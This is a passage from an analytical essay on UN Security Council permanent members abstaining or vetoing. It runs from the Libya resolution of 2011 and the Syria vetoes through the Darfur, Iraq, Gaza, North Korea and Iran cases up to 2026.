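The resolution excluded "a foreign occupation force of any form on any part of Libyan territory", but not other foreign soldiers, such as advisers or special forces. It did not specify when a threat to civilians would end or whether the government's headquarters were a lawful target. The authority to protect civilians applied "notwithstanding" the arms embargo, and France relied on this when it dropped weapons to rebels that summer. The authority to use force had no end date, although the panel of experts had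 an initial term of one year.

### Why China and Russia abstained

Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, complained that the sponsors had not answered basic questions about how the measures would be enforced, who would enforce them, and what limits there would be on the use of force. He warned of unpredicted consequences and said that Russia had earlier pressed for a ceasefire resolution that could have saved many lives. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, said that his country always opposed force while peaceful means remained. China too had asked specific questions and received no answers. According to the United Nations summary of the meeting, he said that China had let the resolution pass because it respected the requests of the Arab League and the African Union.

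Li's reference to the African Union is odd, because a week earlier the Union's Peace and Security Council had issued a communiqué rejecting any foreign military intervention in Libya. The votes of the three African members of the Security Council gave China a better justification for abstaining than the communiqué did.

The elected members that abstained had similar worries. Germany foresaw a long war and heavy loss of life, Brazil thought force might do civilians more harm than good, and India objected that nobody knew who would carry out the measures. Several members also made clear at the meeting that they wanted Gaddafi gone. Britain, Colombia and Lebanon, which all voted in favour, said his government had lost its legitimacy, and Germany, though it abstained, told him to give up power immediately.

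Moscow's decision to abstain surprised observers at the time. Equilibri (2011) thought it could be seen as an unprecedented moment in Russian foreign policy. Kaczmarski (2011), in *Russia on the military intervention in Libya*, an analysis for a Warsaw research institute, attributes it mainly to the Arab League's request and Russia's ties with France, which led the push for intervention. Russia also seemed to think Gaddafi would not last. Since Brazil, China and India abstained too, it could leave responsibility for the outcome with the West. Kaczmarski adds that President Dmitry Medvedev may have decided somewhat hastily, after consulting few people.

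Libya was at most a marginal partner of Russia. It bought Russian weapons, and in January 2010 Prime Minister Vladimir Putin announced new contracts worth about $1.8 billion. But Russia voted for the arms embargo that stopped those sales, and it did little to protect Gaddafi diplomatically. Kaczmarski describes North Africa as a region of secondary importance to Moscow. China had a large commercial presence in Libya and evacuated more than 35,000 of its citizens when the fighting began, but it had no alliance with Gaddafi and also voted for the embargo. As in the earlier cases in which a permanent member abstained, the tie was weak and states in the region wanted action, but in Libya the abstentions allowed more severe measures.

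### The campaign and the mandate

France, Britain and the United States began air strikes on 19 March, and NATO took command at the end of the month. The first strikes stopped the advance on Benghazi. In April the African Union proposed a ceasefire and talks, which Gaddafi accepted in principle, but the rebels refused because the plan left him in power. A few days later Presidents Obama and Sarkozy and Prime Minister Cameron wrote in a joint newspaper article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO must continue its operations as long as he was in power. Tripoli fell in August. On 20 October NATO aircraft hit a convoy in which Gaddafi was fleeing his home town of Sirte, and rebels then captured and killed him. The operation ended on 31 October.

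Russia, China, South Africa and others accused the intervening states of turning a mandate to protect civilians into one for changing the government. A British parliamentary committee later largely agreed. According to Forces News' *MPs Slam 'Opportunist' Cameron Over Libya Bombing Campaign*, the committee's 2016 report found that a limited intervention had become an "opportunist policy of regime change" based on poor intelligence. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence*, Lord Richards, who headed the British armed forces during the campaign, said that one aim "morphed almost ineluctably" into the other as people realised that protecting civilians almost certainly meant confronting Gaddafi and his regime.

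The British government rejected the charge, Hirst reported for the same outlet. It replied that the Arab League had called for the intervention, the Council had authorised it, and Britain had stayed within the UN mandate throughout. Middle East Eye's *UK government rejects MPs' criticism of Libya intervention* also quotes the government's argument that it was "entirely appropriate" to strike military sites once Gaddafi had failed to implement a ceasefire.

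This answer is legally respectable for most of the campaign. If a government's army is the threat to civilians, destroying that army protects them, and the resolution ruled out no means except occupation. The answer is weaker for the last two months, when the rebels were besieging Sirte and the civilians in most danger there were under rebel shellfire. It also does little to meet the political complaint, because leaders who say they will keep bombing until a ruler leaves are pursuing his removal, even if they also have other aims. Lord Richards's account makes matters worse for future sponsors, because it implies that they could sincerely promise a limited operation and still end up overthrowing the government.

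### How an abstaining member loses control

A permanent member has most of its influence over a measure before the vote, when it can bargain over the wording and threaten a veto. Once the Council has adopted the text, the states that carry it out decide what it means in practice. Russia and China could protest about the bombing but could not withdraw the authorisation. Resolution 1973 had no end date, so ending the authorisation required a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed. The Council ended it in resolution 2016 of 27 October, a week after Gaddafi's death.

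A patron that has learned this will judge a draft by the broadest reading its sponsors might later adopt. The sponsors' assurances are of little use because the sponsors cannot bind themselves, so the safe course is to veto even a draft that looks mild.

Medvedev reasoned almost this way in an interview with the *Financial Times* in June 2011. The Hindu reported him as saying that resolution 1973 was "not a bad one" but that others had turned it into cover for a senseless military operation. If Western leaders had told him they were going to bomb, he said, "I would have issued different instructions to our U.N. envoy". He then applied the lesson to Syria, where President Bashar al-Assad's forces had been killing protesters since March. He said that a resolution might only condemn the use of force, but the planes would then take off and he would be told that the bombers were part of the condemnation.

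News reports differed over how firmly he had committed himself. The Hindu wrote that he had vowed to veto any such resolution, while The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Opposes UN Vote on Syria* (2011) said that he had stopped short of promising a veto.

Gulf News' *Russia refuses to support any resolution* summarised his complaint as being "all but tricked" over Libya, but his own words from March contradict this. On 21 March, the third day of bombing, he told reporters that Russia had not used its veto because the resolution broadly, though not fully, reflected its understanding of the situation. Interfax's *Expressions like "crusades" unacceptable with respect to situation in Libya* (2011) quotes him calling this "a qualified refusal from vetoing, proceeding from the consequences that were quite clear". He also accepted that ground operations could not be entirely ruled out. A columnist in The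 Moscow Times asked at the time how anyone had expected to enforce a no-fly zone without hitting air defences and aircraft, and called the suggestion of a trick childish.

So Russia knew that it was permitting air strikes, but it may well not have expected them to last seven months and end with Gaddafi's overthrow. That narrower grievance is enough to support the argument about losing control, even if nobody lied.

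Medvedev also had a domestic reason to present himself as deceived. Putin had called the resolution "deficient" and compared it to a medieval call to crusade, and Medvedev had publicly rebuked him for the language. Each month of bombing made the abstention harder to defend at home, and blaming Western bad faith was easier than admitting a misjudgment. On 24 September 2011 the two announced that Putin would return to the presidency. Russia vetoed the first draft resolution on Syria ten days later.

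### The vetoes on Syria

European members proposed the draft of 4 October 2011. It condemned human rights violations in Syria, demanded an end to the violence and called for a political process led by Syrians. Under the draft, the Council would review Syria's compliance after 30 days and consider its options, including measures under Article 41, the Charter article on sanctions and other steps short of force. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria’s Crackdown* (2011) gives the vote as nine in favour, two against (China and Russia) and four abstentions (Brazil, India, Lebanon and South Africa).

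Explaining his veto, Churkin said that the Council could not consider Syria apart from the Libyan experience and that he was alarmed to hear NATO's conduct in Libya described as a model. He said a demand for a ceasefire there had turned into a civil war, and an arms embargo into a naval blockade. According to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011), Medvedev complained that week that the sponsors had refused a Russian provision against foreign military interference. He said this could only mean that they were not excluding "a repetition of the Libyan scenario".

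The sponsors answered that the draft had nothing to do with force. Britain's ambassador said that they had removed the sanctions from the draft and cited Article 41 to make clear that any later steps would be non-military. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, called the comparison with Libya a ruse by governments that would rather sell arms to Syria. Refusing the Russian clause was still a mistake, because the sponsors would have given up little by accepting it, given their stated intentions, and a veto after that would have been much harder to justify by pointing to Libya.

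China joined Russia in ten of its 18 vetoes on Syria, by the count of Security Council Report. Sorted by date, the 18 fall into distinct phases:

| Years | Drafts Russia vetoed | Also vetoed by China | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 3 | 3 | Condemnation, political transition, threats of sanctions |
| 2014 | 1 | 1 | Referral to the International Criminal Court |
| 2016–2018 | 8 | 2 | Fighting in Aleppo, chemical weapons |
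| 2019–2023 | 6 | 4 | Fighting in Idlib, aid across the border |

Most of the 18 vetoes that supporters of the Libya explanation often cite are poor evidence for it. Fourteen came after Russia's air force began fighting on Assad's side in September 2015, when Russia was defending its own war. Several of the later drafts dealt with inquiries into chemical attacks or food and medicine for civilians, and it is difficult to see how a foreign power could have used permission for aid convoys as authority to bomb Damascus.

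### How much of this Libya explains

The first four vetoes are the better test, but even there Russia had reasons unrelated to Libya. Syria had long bought Russian arms and let the Russian navy use a base at Tartus. IDSA's *Reading the Veto on Syria*, from a defence institute in New Delhi, notes that the October draft called for restraint in supplying weapons to Syria, which might have hurt both Russia and China as suppliers. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *China/Russia Veto A Victory For ‘Impunity, Inaction And Injustice’* (2011) blamed "sectional political interests and convenient alliances". Churkin denied that Russia was an advocate of Assad's government, but in the same speech he warned that its collapse could destabilise the region. If Russia believed this, it might have vetoed the draft even without the bombing of Libya.

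Russia had also resisted sanctions on other governments before 2011. According to the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, Moscow had no interests in Zimbabwe when it vetoed the draft resolution on that country in 2008, and acted on principle. Medvedev had just joined the other G8 leaders in criticising President Robert Mugabe, but Moscow would not approve the harsh economic sanctions in the Council draft. Russia took a similar position on Syria. In August 2011 it accepted a Council statement condemning the violence, but in October it vetoed a text that hinted at sanctions. On this evidence, Russia departed from its usual practice when it abstained on Libya and returned to it with the Syria veto.

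The strongest evidence that Libya did change votes comes from South Africa, which had voted for resolution 1973 and had much less at stake in Syria than Russia did. In October 2011 it abstained on the Syria draft. Its ambassador said that states had abused earlier Council texts and gone far beyond their mandates. He suspected that sanctions on Syria would be a prelude to other actions, and objected that the sponsors had rejected language opposing military intervention. The draft received nine votes, the minimum for adoption, so one more such abstention would have defeated it without a veto. A sponsor planning for the votes of China and Russia could easily overlook the Libyan campaign's effect on other members' votes.

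Four months later, in February 2012, the sponsors tried again with a draft that met the stated objection. They included a statement that nothing in it authorised measures under Article 42, the Charter article on military force, and they dropped the threat of sanctions. South Africa and India, which had abstained in October, voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the draft.

The comparison is imperfect because the Arab League also backed the February draft. Still, it suggests that a guarantee against another Libya mattered a good deal to South Africa and India but was not enough for Russia and China. A defender of the Libya explanation can reply that Russia and China feared the removal of Assad more than the use of force, since the February draft supported an Arab League plan under which Assad would hand power to his deputy. This is a fair point, though a patron would object to a plan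 for replacing its partner even if the Libya intervention had never happened.

China's motives are less clear. It had much less at stake in Syria than Russia, so the memory of Libya could explain more of its behaviour. Yet its ambassador did not mention Libya in the UN's summary of the October meeting, and instead cited non-interference and the risk that sanctions would make matters worse. China could also have vetoed so that Russia would not veto alone, as it had over Myanmar and Zimbabwe. Its eight decisions not to join a Russian veto on Syria, all after 2015, fit that explanation better than a fixed policy of blocking every measure.

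From March 2011 to the end of 2014, Russia and China vetoed drafts on only one foreign government, Syria's. If Libya had closed the route generally, they should have vetoed drafts about other states too. Russia cast its only other veto in those years to protect itself, against a draft on the Crimean referendum. This count omits threats that kept drafts from reaching a vote, which Libya may have made more common. Both countries still abstained later on measures against partners, including the arms embargo on South Sudan in 2018 and the resolution on Myanmar in 2022.

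### Force and other coercive measures

Much of the disagreement comes from treating permission to use force the same as other coercive measures. Only permission to use force gives other governments an open-ended power that the abstaining member cannot take back. A sanctions committee consists of all fifteen Council members and normally decides by consensus, so a permanent member that abstained on an asset freeze can still block new names for the list. An arms embargo can also be misused, as Churkin said of the blockade, but the resolution can limit who may inspect ships and where.

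Russia's later conduct on the use of force supports the view that Libya mattered. After a chemical attack near Damascus in August 2013, Russia and the United States negotiated a resolution on destroying Syria's chemical weapons. *US Retreats, UN Syria Resolution Won’t Include Military Option*, a news brief from that September, reports that Russian officials cited Libya and refused any wording that hinted at military action. Resolution 2118 passed unanimously without authorizing force. Under it, the Council would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply, but in practice that required a further vote, which Russia could veto. China still cited Libya in April 2026, over Iran.

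From resolution 1973 to the end of 2025, the Council did not again authorise outside states to attack a sitting government without its consent, but such authorisations had always been rare. The nearest earlier case was Haiti in July 1994, when the Council authorised a force to remove the military rulers, and there the exiled president had asked for help. Nearly seventeen years passed between the Haiti and Libya authorisations, longer than the period from Libya to the end of 2025. The gap after 2011 might therefore have been expected anyway, and the case that Libya affected later decisions on force rests mostly on what Russian and Chinese diplomats have said and on the wording they have demanded.

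For other coercive measures, the evidence is mixed even within Syria. In February 2011 Russia and China voted to refer Libya to the International Criminal Court, but in May 2014 they vetoed a referral for Syria. Churkin argued then that the Libyan referral had added fuel to the conflict, extending the lesson of Libya to a measure that involved no bombing. Yet two months later both countries voted for resolution 2165, which let UN aid convoys cross into Syria without the government's permission. The resolution was binding and overrode Assad's control of his borders, but it applied only to named crossing points. Unlike the authority to use force in Libya, it would lapse after 180 days unless the Council voted to renew it, and Russia later used that leverage to reduce the number of crossings.

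## The view that abstention is bought with a weak resolution

The limits on the Syrian aid crossings made them easier for Russia and China to accept. Concessions like these are the basis of another objection to relying on abstention. The objection is that sponsors who want a permanent member to abstain remove enforcement measures from a draft until it no longer threatens the member's partner, and that the member then lets the resolution pass but does little to carry it out.

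This objection claims that the concessions made the measure ineffective, and that a member that abstained cooperates less afterwards than one that voted yes. The two claims need separate evidence. The Council's dealings with Darfur, Iraq and Gaza give some evidence on both.

### The Darfur referral

In 2003 rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, rose against the government of Omar al-Bashir. The army and allied Janjaweed militias then attacked civilians from the rebels' ethnic groups. In January 2005 a UN commission of inquiry recommended that the Council refer the situation to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Sudan had not joined the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, so the court could not act there without a referral.

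The United States objected in principle to ICC trials of people from states outside the treaty, and would have preferred a new tribunal in Africa. But it had also declared that genocide had occurred in Darfur, which would have made a veto hard to explain. Britain, as sponsor, put forward a draft with several clauses that met American concerns:

- Personnel from non-member states other than Sudan, serving in operations there that the Council or the African Union had authorised, would answer only to their own country's courts unless that country agreed otherwise.
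- The UN would pay none of the costs. The ICC's member states would pay, along with any volunteers.
- Sudan and the other parties to the conflict had to cooperate with the ICC, but the Council only urged other states to do so and recognised that non-members had no duties under the Rome Statute.

The Council adopted the draft as resolution 1593 on 31 March 2005, by eleven votes to none, with Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstaining. The UN Security Council's *Reports of the Secretary-General on the Sudan* (2005), the record of the meeting, shows that members openly discussed the concessions made in return for abstention. The American delegate, Anne Patterson, said the protection for her country's nationals was one reason the United States did not oppose the text. She also warned that Washington might withhold funding if anyone tried to move the costs to the UN.

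These concessions lost the sponsors Brazil's vote. Brazil supported the referral but abstained because it thought the exemptions went too far, and said that the Council should not approve a referral "at any cost". Greece also disliked the exemptions but voted yes because it thought an imperfect resolution was better than none. The Philippines voted yes too, but complained that the exemption was killing the ICC's credibility. Crimes of War shows a protest in Khartoum two days later and reports Sudanese hard-liners' complaint that Sudanese suspects would go to The Hague while Americans were exempt.

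The exemption did little damage to the prosecutions, because everyone the ICC has publicly charged over Darfur is Sudanese. The weak duty on other states mattered more. The ICC issued a warrant for Bashir in 2009 and added genocide charges in 2010, but he stayed in power and continued to travel. In June 2011, President Hu Jintao gave him a red-carpet welcome in Beijing. VOA's *Hu, Bashir Open Talks After Red-Carpet Welcome* (2011) describes China as a key arms supplier to Sudan and the biggest buyer of its oil. Because China had not joined the Rome Statute, the resolution merely urged it to cooperate, so China could let the referral pass and later welcome the main suspect without breaking any obligation.

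The ICC's own members also failed to arrest Omar al-Bashir. South Africa let him leave in 2015, and Jordan did the same in 2017. That year the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council that it had acted on none of the ICC's 13 findings of non-compliance, according to UN News' *‘Pervading toxic culture of impunity’ for alleged war crimes*. She had already halted active investigations in December 2014. DW's *ICC shelves Darfur crime investigations* (2014) reports that she blamed the Council's inaction and said she was moving resources to other cases. The funding clause presumably made that choice harder to avoid, since the Council had given the ICC a large investigation and no money for it.

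Until 2020 the case strongly supported the objection. The Sudanese army overthrew Bashir in April 2019 and imprisoned him, but declined to hand him over to the ICC. Ali Kushayb, a Janjaweed leader wanted since 2007, surrendered in the Central African Republic and entered ICC custody in June 2020. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the judges convicted him in October 2025 on 27 counts, including ordering murder and rape, and sentenced him that December to 20 years in prison. The court expects to decide the appeals in the first half of 2027.

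This was the ICC's first conviction in a situation that the Council had referred to it. The Central African Republic is an ICC member, so its duty to surrender him came from the Rome Statute, not the Council. But the judges would have had no jurisdiction over his crimes in Darfur without resolution 1593.

One conviction in twenty years is still a poor result. Anderson (2026) reports in *Banda* that the judges have reluctantly let the prosecutor drop the case against Abdallah Banda, a former rebel commander who is now a general in Sudan's army. Bashir has never appeared in The Hague. On 8 November 2026 the army again detained Ahmed Haroun, a former minister facing 42 charges, who had left prison during the current civil war. ABC News' *Sudan’s military again detains International Criminal Court fugitive Haroun, lawyers say* (2026) quotes lawyers who linked the detention to his podcast interview,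 so the detention may have had nothing to do with the ICC. Ten days later Human Rights Watch's *Sudan* (2026) called on the authorities to transfer him to the court.

The 2005 votes predicted later cooperation poorly. The United States abstained but supported the ICC's work on Sudan for years. In 2008 it abstained on resolution 1828, which renewed the peacekeeping force in Darfur, because the text noted African requests to suspend the case against Bashir. Russia voted for the referral and is now among the ICC's harshest critics, especially since the court issued a warrant for President Putin in 2023. Washington's later hostility came from a different dispute, over warrants for Israeli leaders. By July 2026, according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026), it was campaigning to abolish the court.

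The United States demanded the same concessions for its support as it had for its abstention. Resolution 1970, which referred Libya to the International Criminal Court by a unanimous vote, contained almost the same clauses on foreign personnel and costs.

### Inspectors for Iraq

In the 1999 bargain over Iraq, by contrast, the sponsors gave up economic pressure but kept the inspectors' formal powers. UNSCOM, a UN commission, had been disarming Iraq since the Gulf War of 1991. It withdrew in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing inspections, and Iraq refused to let it return. Reports that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on the Iraqi government further damaged the commission's standing.

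Russia, France and China wanted to relax the sanctions on Iraq. Russian and French companies had oil agreements with Iraq that could not take effect while the sanctions lasted, and Iraq owed Moscow several billion dollars. After most of a year of negotiation, the Council adopted resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999 by eleven votes to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with another inspectorate, UNMOVIC, whose staff would be UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments. It also removed the limit on how much oil Iraq could sell to pay for civilian supplies. If Iraq cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days after the new monitoring system was working, the Council intended to suspend the main sanctions for renewable periods of 120 days.

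The three permanent members abstained partly because they found the terms for suspension too vague. But the demand for access was about as strong as it could be on paper, since Iraq had to give the inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted" entry. Iraq rejected the resolution and did not admit a single UNMOVIC inspector for nearly three years. It still benefited from the higher oil sales the resolution allowed, because the sponsors had not made them conditional on admitting inspectors. The sponsors could have avoided this mistake, which had little to do with how the permanent members voted.

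In September 2002, four days after President George W. Bush threatened action in a speech to the General Assembly, Iraq agreed to readmit the inspectors. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply, strengthened the inspectors' powers and warned of "serious consequences". Inspections began on 27 November. Before withdrawing in March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, usually with prompt access, and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. Its head, Hans Blix, still complained that Iraq had left important questions about its old weapons unanswered.

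The threat of invasion seems to explain Iraq's change of course in 2002 better than the Council's unanimity does. American and British forces were preparing to invade, and Iraq agreed to readmit the inspectors almost eight weeks before the unanimous vote. All five permanent members had also voted in 1991 to create UNSCOM, yet Iraq obstructed that body for years and eventually shut it out. The split vote probably did encourage Iraq to hold out during the three lost years, since three permanent members had shown that they would not press it hard.

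The abstentions of 1999 did leave the Council with an inspectorate, UNMOVIC, that it could use once Iraq agreed to inspections. While it waited, UNMOVIC recruited and trained inspectors, studied satellite images and chose sites to inspect, so it could start work less than three weeks after resolution 1441. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons. This did not prevent the invasion, but the American-led search that followed found none either.

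### The Gaza ceasefire demand

By March 2024 the United States had vetoed three drafts on the war in Gaza that began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Russia and China had also vetoed an American draft, on 22 March. Three days later the ten elected members proposed a short draft that demanded an immediate ceasefire for the month of Ramadan, leading to a "lasting sustainable ceasefire". It also demanded the immediate and unconditional release of all hostages. The Council adopted it as resolution 2728 by fourteen votes to none, with the United States abstaining.

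Shortly before the vote, the sponsors changed the call for a "permanent" ceasefire to a "lasting" one, as the United States preferred. Russia proposed restoring "permanent", but only three members voted for its amendment. The draft already had larger limits. It provided for no monitors, set no penalty for non-compliance, and called for a ceasefire during a month that had only about two weeks left.

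In her explanation of vote, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that her government supported some of the aims of "this non-binding resolution" but had not voted yes because the sponsors had refused to add a condemnation of Hamas. Officials in Washington also called the text non-binding and said that American policy had not changed. Defenders of that description can point out that the Council wrote "demands" rather than "decides" and did not mention Chapter VII.

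China and Mozambique answered that Council resolutions are binding, and a UN spokesman said much the same. Under the test that the International Court of Justice set in 1971, neither the missing reference to Chapter VII nor the choice of verb is decisive. Lawyers generally treat resolution 598 of 1987, in which the Council "demanded" a ceasefire between Iran and Iraq, as binding, but that resolution does not settle the matter because it expressly invoked Articles 39 and 40, which belong to Chapter VII. The demand for a ceasefire in Gaza was probably binding as well, though the American position was not as unreasonable as its critics suggested.

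The label mattered more politically than legally. By using it, Washington signalled to Israel that it would attach no consequences to ignoring the resolution, and the United States continued to supply weapons. Israel cancelled a delegation's visit to Washington in protest at the abstention and went on fighting. Hamas welcomed the resolution but did not release the hostages, although the Council had demanded their unconditional release. Ramadan ended on 9 April with no ceasefire. The next truce began in January 2025, after months of mediation by Egypt, Qatar and the United States.

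Direct American pressure had a quicker effect, though on a smaller matter. On 1 April an Israeli strike killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. Three days later President Biden told Prime Minister Netanyahu that American policy would depend on what Israel did to protect civilians and aid workers. Within hours Israel announced that it would open another crossing for aid. The United States could evidently influence Israel when it chose to, but in the Council it had let a demand pass and then played it down.

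Of the three bargains, this one fits the objection best, though the sponsors gave up less than the result might suggest. If the text had included the word "permanent" and cited Chapter VII, it would have been harder to dismiss in law, but the Council would still have depended on the United States to put pressure on Israel.

### When cooperation ends later

A patron can also withdraw support years after letting a measure through. In 2009, in resolution 1874, the Council created a panel of experts, which investigated breaches of the sanctions on North Korea and reported on them regularly. The Council renewed the panel's mandate each year until 2024. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew it again, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the draft. The mandate ended on 30 April.

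Russia said it wanted the sanctions themselves to have an expiry date, which the sponsors had refused. Western governments gave the more convincing explanation that the panel was investigating Russia's purchases of North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

The sanctions on North Korea remain legally binding, but the Council no longer has its own panel of investigators to report who is breaking them. In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a monitoring team outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, dealt with military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team can publish much of what the panel would have, but it does not work for the Council, and governments that distrust its Western sponsors can more easily dismiss its findings.

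The veto shows how a patron can dismantle enforcement, but it is weak evidence against abstention in particular. Russia had voted for the panel in 2009, as had every other member. The weakness lay in the yearly renewal, which gave each permanent member a fresh chance to end the panel. The four measures discussed here had very different time limits:

| Measure | Time limit in the text | Later history |
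|---|---|---|
| Darfur referral, 2005 | None | Still in force |
| UNMOVIC, 1999 | None | The Council closed it in June 2007 |
| Gaza ceasefire demand, 2024 | The month of Ramadan | The month ended with no ceasefire |
| North Korea panel, 2009 | Renewal each year | Russia vetoed renewal in March 2024 |

The Darfur referral has outlasted the political support that produced it. The United States and Russia would probably both block it today, but ending it would take a new resolution, which Britain or France could veto. allAfrica's *Prosecutor Briefs UN Security Council Amid US Attacks on the Court* reports that in January 2026 the ICC's deputy prosecutor, who was under US sanctions, had to brief the Council on Darfur by video because she had not received a US visa. The United States could make her work harder, but it could not cancel the referral on its own.

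Sponsors might therefore do better to accept a weaker measure than an early end date. A patron that remembers Libya will want the opposite. An expiry date is a reasonable demand for an authorisation of force, but it is harder to justify for a court case or a team of investigators, because neither can overthrow a government by itself and the work may take many years.

### What a weak resolution can still achieve

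Defenders of these bargains reply that a resolution with little enforcement can still create an institution, establish a legal finding or give governments a basis for their own sanctions. Some cases provide evidence for each of these effects, but Gaza provides little for any of them.

UNMOVIC is the clearest example of an institution that became useful later, and the Darfur referral similarly gave an existing court jurisdiction it could use later. In both cases the benefit depended on events the sponsors did not control. Iraq let inspectors in under threat of invasion, and Kushayb surrendered after Bashir's government had fallen. A weak measure can keep an option available until politics changes, but the victims may wait for decades. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that the ICC was still hearing argument on reparations for Kushayb's victims that September, after many had waited more than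 twenty years.

Legal findings can be useful before the target state changes its conduct. In the Namibia opinion, the International Court of Justice derived duties for every UN member from the finding of illegality in resolution 276, on which France and Britain had abstained. The Court also cited resolution 2334, on Israeli settlements, in its July 2024 advisory opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory. South Africa nevertheless stayed in Namibia until 1990, and Israel has continued to build settlements. Resolution 2728 made no comparable finding. The Court took note of it three days after its adoption, in an order in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, but based the order on the Genocide Convention.

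Sanctions on individuals over Darfur show how governments can build on a limited Council measure. Two days before the referral, the Council adopted resolution 1591, which provided for travel bans and asset freezes, with Algeria, China and Russia abstaining. It listed no one for more than a year, and then only four people, in resolution 1672, on which China and Russia again abstained. The next day President Bush ordered American asset freezes over Darfur and cited both resolutions. The United States could have acted without the Council, so the benefit to it was mostly political. Some other governments needed a Council decision as a legal basis for sanctions. New Zealand, for example, had no general law at the time that allowed it to impose them on its own.

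Despite these benefits, a weak resolution can discredit the body that has to carry it out. According to the United Nations, Bensouda told the Council in June 2015 that its resolutions on Darfur had amounted in practice to "no more than an empty promise". Other leaders learned from Bashir's journeys that they could ignore a warrant. Yet the referral gave his opponents a legal standard they still use. In November 2026 dozens of Sudanese groups cited resolution 1593 when they accused the military authorities of obstructing justice, according to allAfrica's *Sudanese Civil Society Orgs Urge Action to Secure Arrest of ICC Indictees* (2026).

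Whether a sponsor should accept the trade depends on what it could otherwise get. Suppose a weak text is certain to pass and is worth a third as much as a strong one. If the sponsor can make only one attempt, the strong text is better only if its chance of passing exceeds one in three. Often a sponsor can try the strong text first and return with a weaker one, as Belgium and Germany did over Syrian aid in July 2020, although each failed vote causes delay. A weakened draft may still fail, as the sponsors of one on the Strait of Hormuz found in 2026.

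The hardest part of that calculation is estimating the value of the weak resolution. Sponsors can do this by assuming that the abstaining member will do nothing to help. A resolution keeps much of its value under that assumption if it creates a body that can work outside the partner's territory, or gives a court jurisdiction that any cooperative state can help enforce. It loses nearly all of its value if it makes a demand that only the abstaining member could get its partner to obey.

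## Iran in 2026: one resolution passed and two vetoed

In March 2026 the Council made demands on Iran that depended heavily on help from its patrons, China and Russia. Both abstained, which let the resolution pass, but they vetoed a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz in April and a draft on sanctions monitoring in September. The three votes are unusually easy to compare because they all concerned Iran and the Council had the same fifteen members each time.

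China buys most of Iran's oil exports, and Russia signed a strategic partnership treaty with Iran in January 2025, though the treaty does not commit either side to defend the other. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran struck back at Israel and at neighbouring states that host American bases, and restricted traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 6 March Iran's UN ambassador said the war had killed more than 1,300 people in Iran, according to Security Council Report's *The Middle East Crisis* (2026).

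The table also includes a rival draft that Russia put to the vote in March. Votes are in favour, against and abstaining.

| Date | Subject | Sponsor | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Condemnation of Iran's attacks on its neighbours | Bahrain, for the Gulf states and Jordan | 13–0–2 | Passed as resolution 2817 |
| 11 March | Call on all parties to stop fighting | Russia | 4–2–9 | Too few votes |
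| 7 April | Protection of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz | Bahrain, with other Gulf states and Jordan | 11–2–2 | China and Russia vetoed it |
| 17 September | Extension of the panel of experts on Iran sanctions | United States | 11–2–2 | China and Russia vetoed it |

### The condemnation of 11 March

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* condemns Iran's attacks on Jordan and the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It declares that the attacks broke international law and seriously endangered peace. The resolution demands that Iran stop them at once and stop threatening its neighbours, including through proxies. It also calls on Iran to obey the laws of war and stop interfering with shipping.

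The resolution imposes no sanctions, does not authorise force and creates no body to check compliance. Under the International Court of Justice's 1971 test, its demands may well bind Iran, but they require almost nothing of anyone else. China could keep buying Iranian oil without breaching the resolution.

Bahrain, an elected member, circulated its draft on 6 March. China and Russia called it unbalanced and confrontational because it left out the American and Israeli strikes. Bahrain slightly moderated the language on Iran's attacks but did not add the strikes. It then put the text under a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline. China and Russia objected, and Bahrain took the draft to a vote without further changes. Both abstained, although the sponsors had conceded almost nothing. The draft had no enforcement measures, so there was little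 to concede.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that his country "had no choice but to abstain", according to Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*. China could have vetoed the resolution, and it did use its veto four weeks later. *China abstains on UN move against Tehran* (Li, 2026) reports that China complained the sponsors had not adequately taken up its proposed revisions. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the text "muddles up cause and effect". Both men nevertheless condemned attacks on civilians, and Fu said China did not support Iran's strikes on the Gulf states.

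Arab News' *UN Security Council adopts resolution demanding end to Iran strikes* (2026) reports 135 co-sponsors, about 70 per cent of the UN's membership. Security Council Report gives 135 in one article and 136 in another. A veto would have set China and Russia against most of the developing world and the states under attack, several of which sell China oil. Pakistan, which has close ties with China, voted in favour and cited solidarity with the Gulf states, where millions of Pakistanis live.

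### Russia's alternative

Russia had circulated its own draft on 7 March. The draft urged all parties to stop their military activities, condemned attacks on civilians and encouraged a return to negotiations, without naming any country. Several members told Russia that the Council should concentrate on the text from the states under attack, but Russia went ahead with its draft, and the Council voted on it shortly after adopting resolution 2817.

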